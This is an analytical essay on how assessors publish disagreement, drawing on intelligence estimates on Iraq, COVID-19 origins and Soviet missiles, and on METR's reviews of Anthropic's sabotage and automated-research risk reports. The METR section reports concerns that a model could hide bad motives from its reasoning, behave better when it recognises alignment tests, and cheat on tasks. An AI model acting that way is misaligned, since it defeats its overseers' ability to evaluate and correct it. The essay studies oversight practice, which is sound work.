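Assessors can disagree even when they work for the same company. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether AI that automates research could cause lasting changes in the global balance of power. It called such changes "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all of the work, but added that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Readers can't tell from this whether the staff's estimates ran from, say, 5 to 10 per cent or from 5 to 90.

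An organisation whose assessors disagree would help readers most by publishing its main judgement together with the individual estimates and the reasons for them. Organisations publish disagreement in five ways, sometimes in combination.

| Form | What the reader learns | What the reader may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | What all the assessors will accept | Whether anyone disagreed, and by how much |
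| Attributed dissent | Who disagrees, on which point and why | How far apart the two sides are |
| Count of views | How many assessors hold each view | How strongly they hold it, and why |
| Spread of individual estimates | How far apart the assessors are, and whether they form camps | Why they differ |
| Separate outside review | Whether someone outside thinks the evidence supports the judgement | What the private evidence behind the review was |

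### Agreed text

An agreed text contains only what everyone involved will accept, so its wording depends on who has to agree. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. By contrast, governments only advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They nominated most of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over its content.

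So no government could delete a finding it disliked. But the experts had different perspectives and still had to agree on wording. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) gives an example from the passage on biological weapons. Some studies suggest that AI helps substantially more than internet browsing with developing such weapons, but more work is needed to confirm this.

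Two experts could accept that statement for different reasons. One might find the studies convincing and regard confirmation as a formality, while the other might expect the results not to replicate. The wording fairly describes incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show whether the experts disagreed about what the evidence means. The IPCC's separate rating for agreement would at least have shown that.

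The experts similarly say that progress in AI up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at about the current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This statement is useful to a government that had been planning for only one of these outcomes. However, an expert who is 90 per cent sure of a slowdown and one who is 90 per cent sure of an acceleration could both accept it. If each expert had assigned a probability to each outcome, readers could see whether most of the experts expected the same one.

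The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Withholding endorsement from a whole document is a weak form of dissent, because readers cannot tell which findings, if any, the government disputes.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

A dissent is much more informative when the dissenter identifies the disputed point and gives reasons. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) open with the view that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". A bracketed note immediately afterwards refers readers to an "alternative view" from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR).

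INR wrote that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, according to a table of the dissents compiled by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The other agencies relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to have another purpose, probably making artillery rockets.

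This let officials ask engineers whether the tubes suited centrifuges or rockets. They could not have done so if INR had written only that it had lower confidence than the other agencies.

The Department of Energy also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Yet The New York Times reported that the department largely agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. A count of agencies for and against that conclusion would have put the department in the majority and hidden its doubts about a central piece of evidence.

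After the invasion in 2003, US investigators found that Iraq had not revived the programme. INR had been closer to the truth, but one case does not show that dissenters are usually right. The stronger reason to publish the dissent is that it identified a weak step in the argument before anyone knew the answer.

Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA released an unclassified white paper on the same subject for the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that it did not mention the dissents by INR, the Department of Energy and the Air Force. Where the agencies disagreed, the white paper attributed the stated view to "most analysts". Readers could infer that some analysts disagreed, but not who or how many they were, or what they thought.

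The CIA also removed signs of uncertainty from judgements that no agency disputed as strongly. It changed "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents to "Baghdad has begun renewed production". *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate* shows that it also cut "We judge that" from the opening sentence.

George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, later said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. This may be true, but it did not help people who had only the white paper. Dissent in a box at the end of a document is easy to lose when someone shortens the document, so the safest place for it is the same sentence as the main judgement. The CIA could have written, "Most agencies judge that Iraq has restarted its nuclear programme, but the State Department's analysts do not find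 the evidence compelling."

Under the directive ICD 203, ODNI now requires analysts to bring significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies, "to the attention of customers". The directive does not prescribe a form, so a footnote, a text box or a count could satisfy it.

### Counting agencies on the origin of COVID-19

The US agencies have mostly published their disagreement about the origin of COVID-19 as a count. Some think the virus most likely passed naturally from an animal to a person, and others think it most likely came from a laboratory accident. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, has consistently favoured a natural origin. The table shows the other agencies' positions.

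| Year | Natural origin | Laboratory | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four | One | Three |
| 2023 | Four | Two: FBI and Energy | Two: CIA and one other |
| 2025 | Four | Three: FBI, Energy and CIA | One, if the total is unchanged |

The 2023 figures come from ProPublica and from Worthy News' *U.S. intelligence report suggests government divided on COVID-19 lab leak theory*, which draws on the Associated Press. The 2025 figures come from a memo described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

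A count shows readers that the majority is narrow and that some agencies have no view, both of which "most analysts" would conceal. But the 2023 report did not name the four agencies that favoured a natural origin, so readers could not tell which of them had expertise in biology.

Leaving out agencies' names also makes the history hard to follow. Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions* says Energy favoured a natural origin in 2021 and later changed its position, whereas PolitiFact quotes a report that it had been undecided. Because the intelligence reports didn't name the agencies, readers have to check these accounts against the counts, which support PolitiFact's. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of agencies favouring a natural origin stayed at four and the number without a conclusion fell from three to two. If Energy had left the natural-origin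 group, an undecided agency would have had to join it at about the same time.

The count also leaves out how sure each agency is. Readers knew from the press that the Energy Department reached its view with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence, but ProPublica notes that the 2023 report did not mention these ratings.

A more serious problem is that the count can change when the evidence does not. The CIA moved from "no conclusion" to "laboratory" with low confidence in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that no new intelligence lay behind the change. Officials told CBS News that the CIA had reassessed the same data after the White House convened a panel of outside experts. The Department of Energy had changed its view partly because of new intelligence, according to an official quoted by PolitiFact, but both changes added one to the count for "laboratory".

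If an undecided agency raises its estimate of the chance of a laboratory origin from 50 to 55 per cent, it moves to a new column in the table, although its opinion has hardly changed. If another agency goes from 55 to 90 per cent, the count in each column stays the same. The 2025 memo mentions two agencies that changed their confidence levels because of new reporting, but the table would not show either change.

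The seven agencies share much of their intelligence, so a count of them does not represent seven independent investigations. A reader who treats the count like a vote would overestimate the evidence on each side.

### Why an average can hide two camps

Publishing each assessor's estimate avoids some of these problems, provided that nobody reduces the estimates to a single number. Suppose that five assessors estimate the chance that a model can take over a hardened network without help:

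5%, 5%, 10%, 70%, 80%

The mean is (5 + 5 + 10 + 70 + 80) / 5, or 34 per cent. The median, or middle value, is 10 per cent. Neither shows that three assessors think the capability very unlikely while two think it likely.

No assessor's estimate is within 20 points of the mean, 34 per cent. On the US intelligence scale, that is "unlikely", a term that none of the five would have chosen. The median, 10 per cent, does match one assessor's estimate, but it would be the same if the two high estimates were only 11 and 12 per cent.

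The median can also change suddenly. If the assessor who said 10 per cent moves to 70, the median jumps from 10 to 70 per cent, while the mean rises from 34 to 46. An official who followed only the median might think there had been a major discovery, when one of the five assessors had changed their mind.

Giving the range, 5 to 80 per cent, is better because it shows that the assessors disagree widely. But it doesn't show whether they are split into camps, since estimates of 5, 25, 40, 60 and 80 per cent would have the same range. With five assessors, the simplest solution is to print all five estimates. With a hundred, a chart or table could show how many estimates fall in each interval.

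The mean is still useful for someone who has to act immediately and has no reason to trust one assessor more than another. A developer whose cut-off for imposing safeguards is 20 per cent would impose them if it used the mean, but not if it used the median. The mean is the better guide for decisions that weigh the expected loss from each error, because it depends on how high the high estimates are.

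Somebody with more time should find out why the assessors split into two groups. Perhaps those who said 70 and 80 per cent had seen the model run with better tools, in which case the others might agree once they see the results. Or the two groups might have different networks in mind when they read "hardened". The assessors would need to share evidence in the first case and answer a clearer question in the second, but readers who see only an average can't tell that either is necessary.

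In its February Risk Report, Anthropic published only part of the spread in staff estimates of how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity. It gave a range of 30 to 700 per cent and a median of 100, so readers can't tell whether one person or several said 700 per cent. The same staff also answered a question about whether the model could replace a junior researcher. That question became the subject of the most detailed published disagreement between an AI developer and an outside reviewer.

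### METR's first two reviews

Anthropic has allowed the outside evaluator METR to review several of its risk assessments and publish the results. The first review was a pilot in 2025. According to Anthropic (2025), the company requested reviews from METR and one of its own teams to test a possible accountability process, and published both with the assessment.

METR rates each major claim on whether the developer presented the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. An objection is critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion or is likely to change that conclusion. The separate ratings let METR agree with a claim while criticising the argument for it, which readers could not see from a count of supporters and opponents.

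The pilot concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic thought the risk very low, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed. METR's main objection was to one step in Anthropic's argument, the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be complex, because a model could learn during training not to write such thoughts down, though it considered this unlikely in Opus 4.

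Because METR could question Anthropic's staff, it found an error that a reader of the finished document would have missed. It asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to conceal its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the objections.

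The second assessment, of Claude Opus 4.6, had a similar result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raised two major objections. One was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better in them. METR had also seen the model cheat on METR's tasks in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR suspected that the alignment tests could have missed other misbehaviour.

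The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

METR said it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Someone who heard only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would not know this. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

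### The survey of 16 Anthropic staff

METR examined the survey more closely in its next review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not yet do the work of even an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer provided much support for ruling out this ability. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling it out. Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and connects it to those tools). It reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold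 as defined."

The staff disagreed at first. Eleven chose "unlikely", three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five and said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different".

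Almost a third of the staff had disagreed with the majority, but the result thus became unanimous. There may have been good reasons for this, since an answer based on a misunderstood question is not a real disagreement, and following up is a sensible way to find out. But the Risk Report did not include the original answers, which Anthropic had published only in the model's system card. Reporting both sets of answers with the explanation would have let readers judge for themselves.

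METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out its objections to the survey and rates how serious each is.

| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant; removed from the updated review |
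| There were only 16 responses | Minor |
| The title and wording could encourage answers that made the model look less capable | Minor |
| Following up with the five staff could have put pressure on them | Minor |

The limited choice of answers is the most damaging of these. An employee who thought there was a 1 per cent chance and one who thought there was a 49 per cent chance would both have chosen "unlikely", so sixteen such answers don't show that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

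The small sample matters less than it might seem. If the 16 had been chosen at random and all had said no, up to about 17 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff could still think the answer is yes (the one-sided 95 per cent limit). Asking 200 people would measure the staff's beliefs more precisely, but if they are all wrong about the model in the same way, the larger survey would be wrong too.

METR had reason to worry about that because it had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from software developers in its earlier controlled trials of how AI affects their productivity. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of a model's capabilities if they had not used the model for long.

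The wording might also have influenced the staff. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at stake, and employees read at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The table containing the main question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee might reasonably have inferred which answer the company expected. METR called this effect plausible but did not establish it or measure its size.

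METR also objected to the argument that Anthropic based on the survey, because Opus 4.6 might speed up research dramatically even if it cannot fully automate it. People could choose the direction while AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, and progress might still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had also assumed that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

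### How Anthropic responded

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. In response to METR's questions, Anthropic shared summaries of the conversations with the five employees, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found no reason to think that the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only the summaries. It considered the other material meaningful evidence that the risk was lower.

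METR then expected Anthropic to clarify that one person had never given a direct answer and to add that the question concerned only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. METR dropped these two objections from an updated review but kept the rest, including the one about the lowest available answer.

In May, METR published both its original review and its updated one. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original, because it covers the Risk Report as METR received it. This is good practice, because in the summary of the updated review METR reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and it explains the miscounted survey answer only in an appendix, where a hurried reader could miss it. METR (2026) also advises readers to use the original of its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 assessment.

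### Did METR dispute the conclusion?

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote in its summary, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". If METR had needed to rely only on the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR based its agreement on other evidence. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the model had been publicly available for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field of research. Without this evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of its objections "critical".

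Much of that evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic released the model and judged the risk to be very low. METR's agreement in May therefore supports the judgement as of May, but doesn't show that Anthropic had sufficient grounds for it in February. Developers also cannot use this kind of evidence to judge a model before its release, when the judgement matters most.

The Department of Energy took a similar position on Iraq when it doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but largely agreed that the nuclear programme had revived. That conclusion turned out to be false. METR had better support for the conclusion it accepted, since it could name independent evidence. In both cases, a reader who learned only that the assessors agreed would not have known that one of them had rejected a main part of the argument.

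### Does publishing dissent invite cherry-picking?

People can quote a published disagreement selectively. A critic of Anthropic could quote METR's finding that the evidence was inadequate, and a supporter could quote its agreement that the risk was very low. Both quotations would be accurate. Similarly, in 2023 advocates of the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin pressed their case after the US Department of Energy changed its view and the FBI restated its own, although most agencies still favoured a natural origin or had reached no conclusion, as Scientific American pointed out.

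This is a drawback, but keeping disagreement private does not avoid it. Energy's change of view reached the press months before the government published its 2023 report. The full count then let readers put one agency's opinion in context. In 2002, the CIA itself made the selection when it left INR's dissent out of the white paper, and readers could not correct it because they did not have the original.

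Assessors can make selective quotation harder by putting the conclusion and the objection together, as METR did at the end of its summary, where it agreed and judged the evidence inadequate in a single sentence. Assessors can also say how much a dissent matters, as METR does with its three grades of severity.

### Can a reviewer who depends on the developer be independent?

METR cannot do this work without Anthropic's cooperation. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews. A company could use that veto to block a damaging review, and a reviewer that hopes for access to the next model might soften its criticism without being asked.

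Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked why if a promised review had never appeared. METR also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a published review, which is some evidence that the arrangement did not silence it. It is harder to know whether METR held back in subtler ways. METR has not rated any objection in these reviews "critical", which could mean that the assessments were sound enough or that reviewers hesitate to use their harshest grade.

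METR's later work reduces some of this dependence. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control", according to METR (2026). This is better than a veto because a company can protect its secrets but can't suppress the conclusions.

Access also does not guarantee that the reviewer can check what a company tells it. During the pilot, METR asked to interview employees to see whether their accounts matched the company's written answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models.

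Developers still mostly choose whether a review takes place. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so. Under Anthropic's safety policy, no decision depended on the pilot, so it doesn't show how a developer would respond to a review that stood in the way of a launch.

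### What if the reasons are secret?

When some of the evidence behind a disagreement is too commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, the public has to trust the reviewer's account of it. METR tries to make this easier by reading the unredacted document and answering four questions about the redacted passages: what kind of information they contain, whether the stated reason for removing them is valid, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements.

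The Opus 4.6 assessment had five redactions. METR thought all five were justified, but found that some information in one passage could have been public with little downside for Anthropic. It also suggested a more accurate label for a passage that Anthropic had removed for "public safety reasons". METR reworded one minor objection in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. It told readers about the change and said that no major conclusion depended on the missing detail.

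METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which presents the results of the four-company exercise, states that, except where noted, METR withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's policy now also requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news item on Webull.

The released COVID-19 memo is less helpful. It states that two agencies changed their confidence levels because of new reporting, but the government redacted the agencies' names and the intelligence that explains the change. Readers can't tell whether confidence rose or fell, so they can't use the information to update their own views. The government could probably have disclosed the direction of the change without revealing its sources.

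## How are AI systems judged when the assessor has no access to them?

METR read Anthropic's unredacted reports and questioned its staff. An intelligence agency studying a Chinese company's unreleased model doesn't have that access, and neither does an outside analyst studying what a US developer is running internally. Both have to infer what the model can do from things they can see, such as how many chips the developer has and how good its last public model was.

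A US company often releases some version of its internal model within months, so others can test it, but a foreign state may keep a system secret for as long as it stays useful. Governments can also know little about models developed in their own countries. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes an accord, signed by six technology companies at the White House in September 2026, that creates no enforceable federal requirements. Officials who cannot assess a model themselves have to rely on the developer's assurances.

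### What indirect evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and spending | Roughly how large a model the developer could train | Whether it trained one, and how well |
| Published papers | Methods the developer had mastered by the time of writing | Methods it kept to itself |
| Earlier public models | A level the developer has already reached, and its usual pace | Whether the next model kept to that pace |
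| Staff and leaked accounts | Plans, delays and results that the developer did not announce | Whether the source saw the results or repeated a rumour |
| Observed use | Something the system did at least once | What else it can do and, often, whose system it was |

Spending figures depend on what the analyst counts, though they look precise. *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a Chinese research team's forecast that China would spend about one-eighth as much as the United States in 2026, counting only the capital spending of major technology firms. The ratio is about one-quarter if all AI-related spending is counted ($220 billion against $840 billion). Neither ratio measures the gap in capability, because some of the money pays for running models for customers, and a team with better methods gets more out of the same chips.

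Counting the chips inside a country can also mislead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing capacity to Chinese firms. The US has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. The report about Zhipu is unconfirmed, but it is more useful than a national chip count because it links a shortage to one developer's schedule.

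Observed use is the most direct of the five, if the assessor knows whose system was used. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators about an August 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers had used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services. In her prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she calls the attackers only "cyber actors". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) attributes the campaign to China. Even if that is right, the attackers may have used another country's model, and the campaign would then be evidence of their skill rather than of how capable Chinese AI is.

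### Concealment and boasting

The people who control a secret system also control much of the evidence about it. They can make it look weaker than it is by hiding what it can do, or stronger by boasting. A developer may do both, boasting to investors while hiding its best work from competitors and regulators.

Government action can give developers more reason to conceal what their models can do. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them for everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that US developers may now be wary of showing their most capable models.

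How much an assessor should learn from seeing nothing depends on how likely a sign would have been. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a secret model can do something dangerous, and then finds no sign of it. If a model with the capability would have left a visible sign 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 17 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

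If the developer hides its work so well that a sign would appear only 10 per cent of the time, finding no sign lowers the probability only from 50 to 47 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a developer's claims. If 90 per cent of developers with the capability would claim to have it, and 60 per cent of those without it would too, a claim raises the probability from 50 to 60 per cent.

Assessors who worry about concealment can overcorrect and assume too much is hidden, because a well-hidden programme would leave as little evidence as one that does not exist. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He may be right, but Axios gives no evidence for the claim and no estimate of its probability.

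In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans tend to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for capabilities. She points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind US ones. Those evaluations cover models that outsiders can test, so Chinese developers could still have a better one in private. US companies allege that these developers have relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, though several leading Chinese labs deny it. If the allegation is true, the developers would find it hard to get far ahead of the models they are copying, even with a private model.

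### How far ahead is an unreleased model?

An earlier public model and a measured trend allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Suppose a developer has made between three and nine months of progress since the work behind its public model:

- Three months: 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points
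- Nine months: 14 × 9/12 = 10.5 points

The unreleased model would then be 3.5 to 10.5 points ahead of the public one. This range reflects only uncertainty about the delay, so it is too narrow.

The calculation assumes that progress inside the company matches the public trend. If AI tools made the company's own research twice as productive and its scores rose twice as fast, nine months of progress would add 21 points. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but scores jump when new models arrive, so three months might bring no gain or most of a year's gain. The trend follows the best model from any company, so a developer in third place may be improving faster or more slowly.

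An index that averages many tests may also miss the capability that matters. If a state trained a model mainly for hacking, the model could score only slightly higher on the index but be much better at breaking into networks. A developer's staff may also run an internal model with more computing power and better tools than any customer gets.

Comparing two countries adds a second unknown delay. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the US lead over China at about six months. Suppose this is the gap between public models, and that developers in each country hold back three to nine months of progress. The gap between their unreleased models is six months, plus the American delay, minus the Chinese one:

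- Smallest gap: 6 + 3 − 9 = 0 months
- Largest gap: 6 + 9 − 3 = 12 months

A country with a six-month lead in public models could therefore have anything from no lead to a year's lead in private ones, or 0 to 14 points on the index. Both extremes require one country to release its models quickly and the other slowly, so the middle of the range is more likely unless an assessor has evidence about how long each country waits before releasing its models.

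### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

US intelligence agencies faced a similar problem when they tried to count Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a special estimate later that year, in which analysts judged that the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. The agencies then argued for four years about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, with very little information to settle the question.

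In August 1960, US intelligence agencies still had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs, and could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range. They admitted both gaps in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an estimate the State Department has since published. They described three illustrative programmes rather than one forecast, and each agency stated which it thought closest to the truth.

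| Programme | ICBM launchers by mid-1963 | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| C | 200 | Army and Navy |
| A | 400 | Director of central intelligence |
| Between A and B | 400 to 700 | State Department, Joint Staff and a Defense Department office |
| B | 700 | Air Force |

To fill the gap in the evidence, the analysts reasoned about what Soviet leaders would want. They considered Soviet strategic ideas and production practices, and calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases, but conceded that the results varied too much to rely on. The Army objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the Army thought a large missile force would probably have left visible signs.

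Satellites settled most of the argument about the size of the Soviet missile force. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the CORONA spy satellite's first successful mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, but that definitive proof came only from a mission in late 1961. By September 1961 the agencies had enough new information to cut their estimate sharply. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers, whereas a February 1960 estimate had projected 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

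The agencies had found three launch complexes under construction and a possible fourth, and believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, well below even the Army and Navy's 200.

The Air Force dissented, estimating that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a government can also act aggressively because it is bluffing. In the main text, the other agencies noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

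The analysts' main mistake was to infer what the Soviet Union was building from what it could build and had reason to want. In 1961 they concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and concentrate on a better design. Similarly, a developer with enough chips for a very large training run may be waiting for better chips or a better method.

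The wording of the 1960 estimate was also flawed. The analysts described the three programmes as representing "the range of judgments", but an official could easily have read 200 to 700 as the range of possible outcomes rather than the range of the agencies' views. The agencies all expected a large and rapid build-up, so publishing every agency's view did not help readers who needed to know what would happen if that shared assumption was wrong. A sentence such as "we cannot exclude a force much smaller than programme C" would have warned them.

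Assumptions probably mattered more than secret information here. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence to the Americans and made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, but they did relatively badly on medium-range missiles, which the Americans estimated well. The American estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers in September 1961 was essentially unchanged from the previous one, but was now made "with greater assurance".

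The CIA defended itself in *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper that claims the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on the public and policymakers. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but the paper also says that the estimators themselves were impressed.

A dispute about secret AI systems could last longer than the one about launch complexes. The complexes were large and fixed, so a photograph could show that there were only a few. A photograph of a data centre shows its size and perhaps its power supply, but not what the models inside can do. The models' owner can also copy them to another building.

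### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

In the March 2026 edition of its annual unclassified threat survey, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and states that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It adds that China is driving AI adoption at scale, using its talent, data, government funding and international partnerships.

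None of these statements includes a likelihood, and the document contains no confidence ratings or dissents on any subject. "Most capable competitor" is a ranking, so it would be true whether China was two weeks or three years behind. The agencies report China's aim for 2030 but give no probability that China will achieve it. The previous year's edition did qualify its judgement about China's intentions. Dille, of the technology news site MeriTalk, quotes it as stating that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

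The agencies were more precise about other subjects. They projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the US would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and estimated that al-Qaeda "probably" has 15,000 to 28,000 members. They could have given a rough range for China's lag in AI too, since outsiders can at least test its public models.

The agencies offer policymakers more information in a classified setting than a short public document can include. The classified judgements may well have likelihoods and dissents attached, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq did. But the public has only the unclassified version and cannot tell from it whether the agencies agree about China.

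Adding confidence levels could create a different problem because an agency that has never seen a system will often have to report low confidence. Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, complained that such labels mostly give officials permission to disregard an estimate. This objection is weaker when analysts also explain what evidence is missing.

### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies write that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and to fundamentally transform both attack and defence. They continue, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

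The agencies do not say what event is months away. It could be the release of a more powerful model, the spread of existing abilities to criminals, or a change in how companies have to defend themselves. They also give no probability, confidence level or evidence, record no dissent, and write "are anticipated" without saying by whom. Six officials from five countries signed the text, and like other agreed texts, it may hide differences between them.

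The warning left the event unspecified, and journalists supplied different ones. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the warning to mean that advanced hacking models would be publicly available within the year. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, reported that models capable of taking down governments and businesses were only months away. The Record wrote that models will "likely" exceed expectations, a probability word the agencies had not used.

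The agencies were trying to get executives to act, not writing an intelligence assessment, which partly excuses the wording. Their practical advice, like the NCSC's after the Zero Energy result, is sensible on any of these readings. But a company can't tell from the statement whether it has three months or eleven to replace an old system.

### Is China months or weeks behind?

Officials also used the Five Eyes warning to support claims it does not contain. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, said it underscored what his committee had heard from industry leaders, that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching US frontier capabilities. The statement does not mention China. In the same week, Axios quoted President Trump as saying that "we're beating China by a lot", while its reporters described the US lead as eroding.

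These claims conflict less than they seem to, because neither man defined the gap. If China stays six months behind, it will reach each US level six months later but never catch up. Garbarino could call that "months away" and Trump could call it winning by a lot. An official who hears "months away" may conclude that the lead is about to disappear, and support a very different policy.

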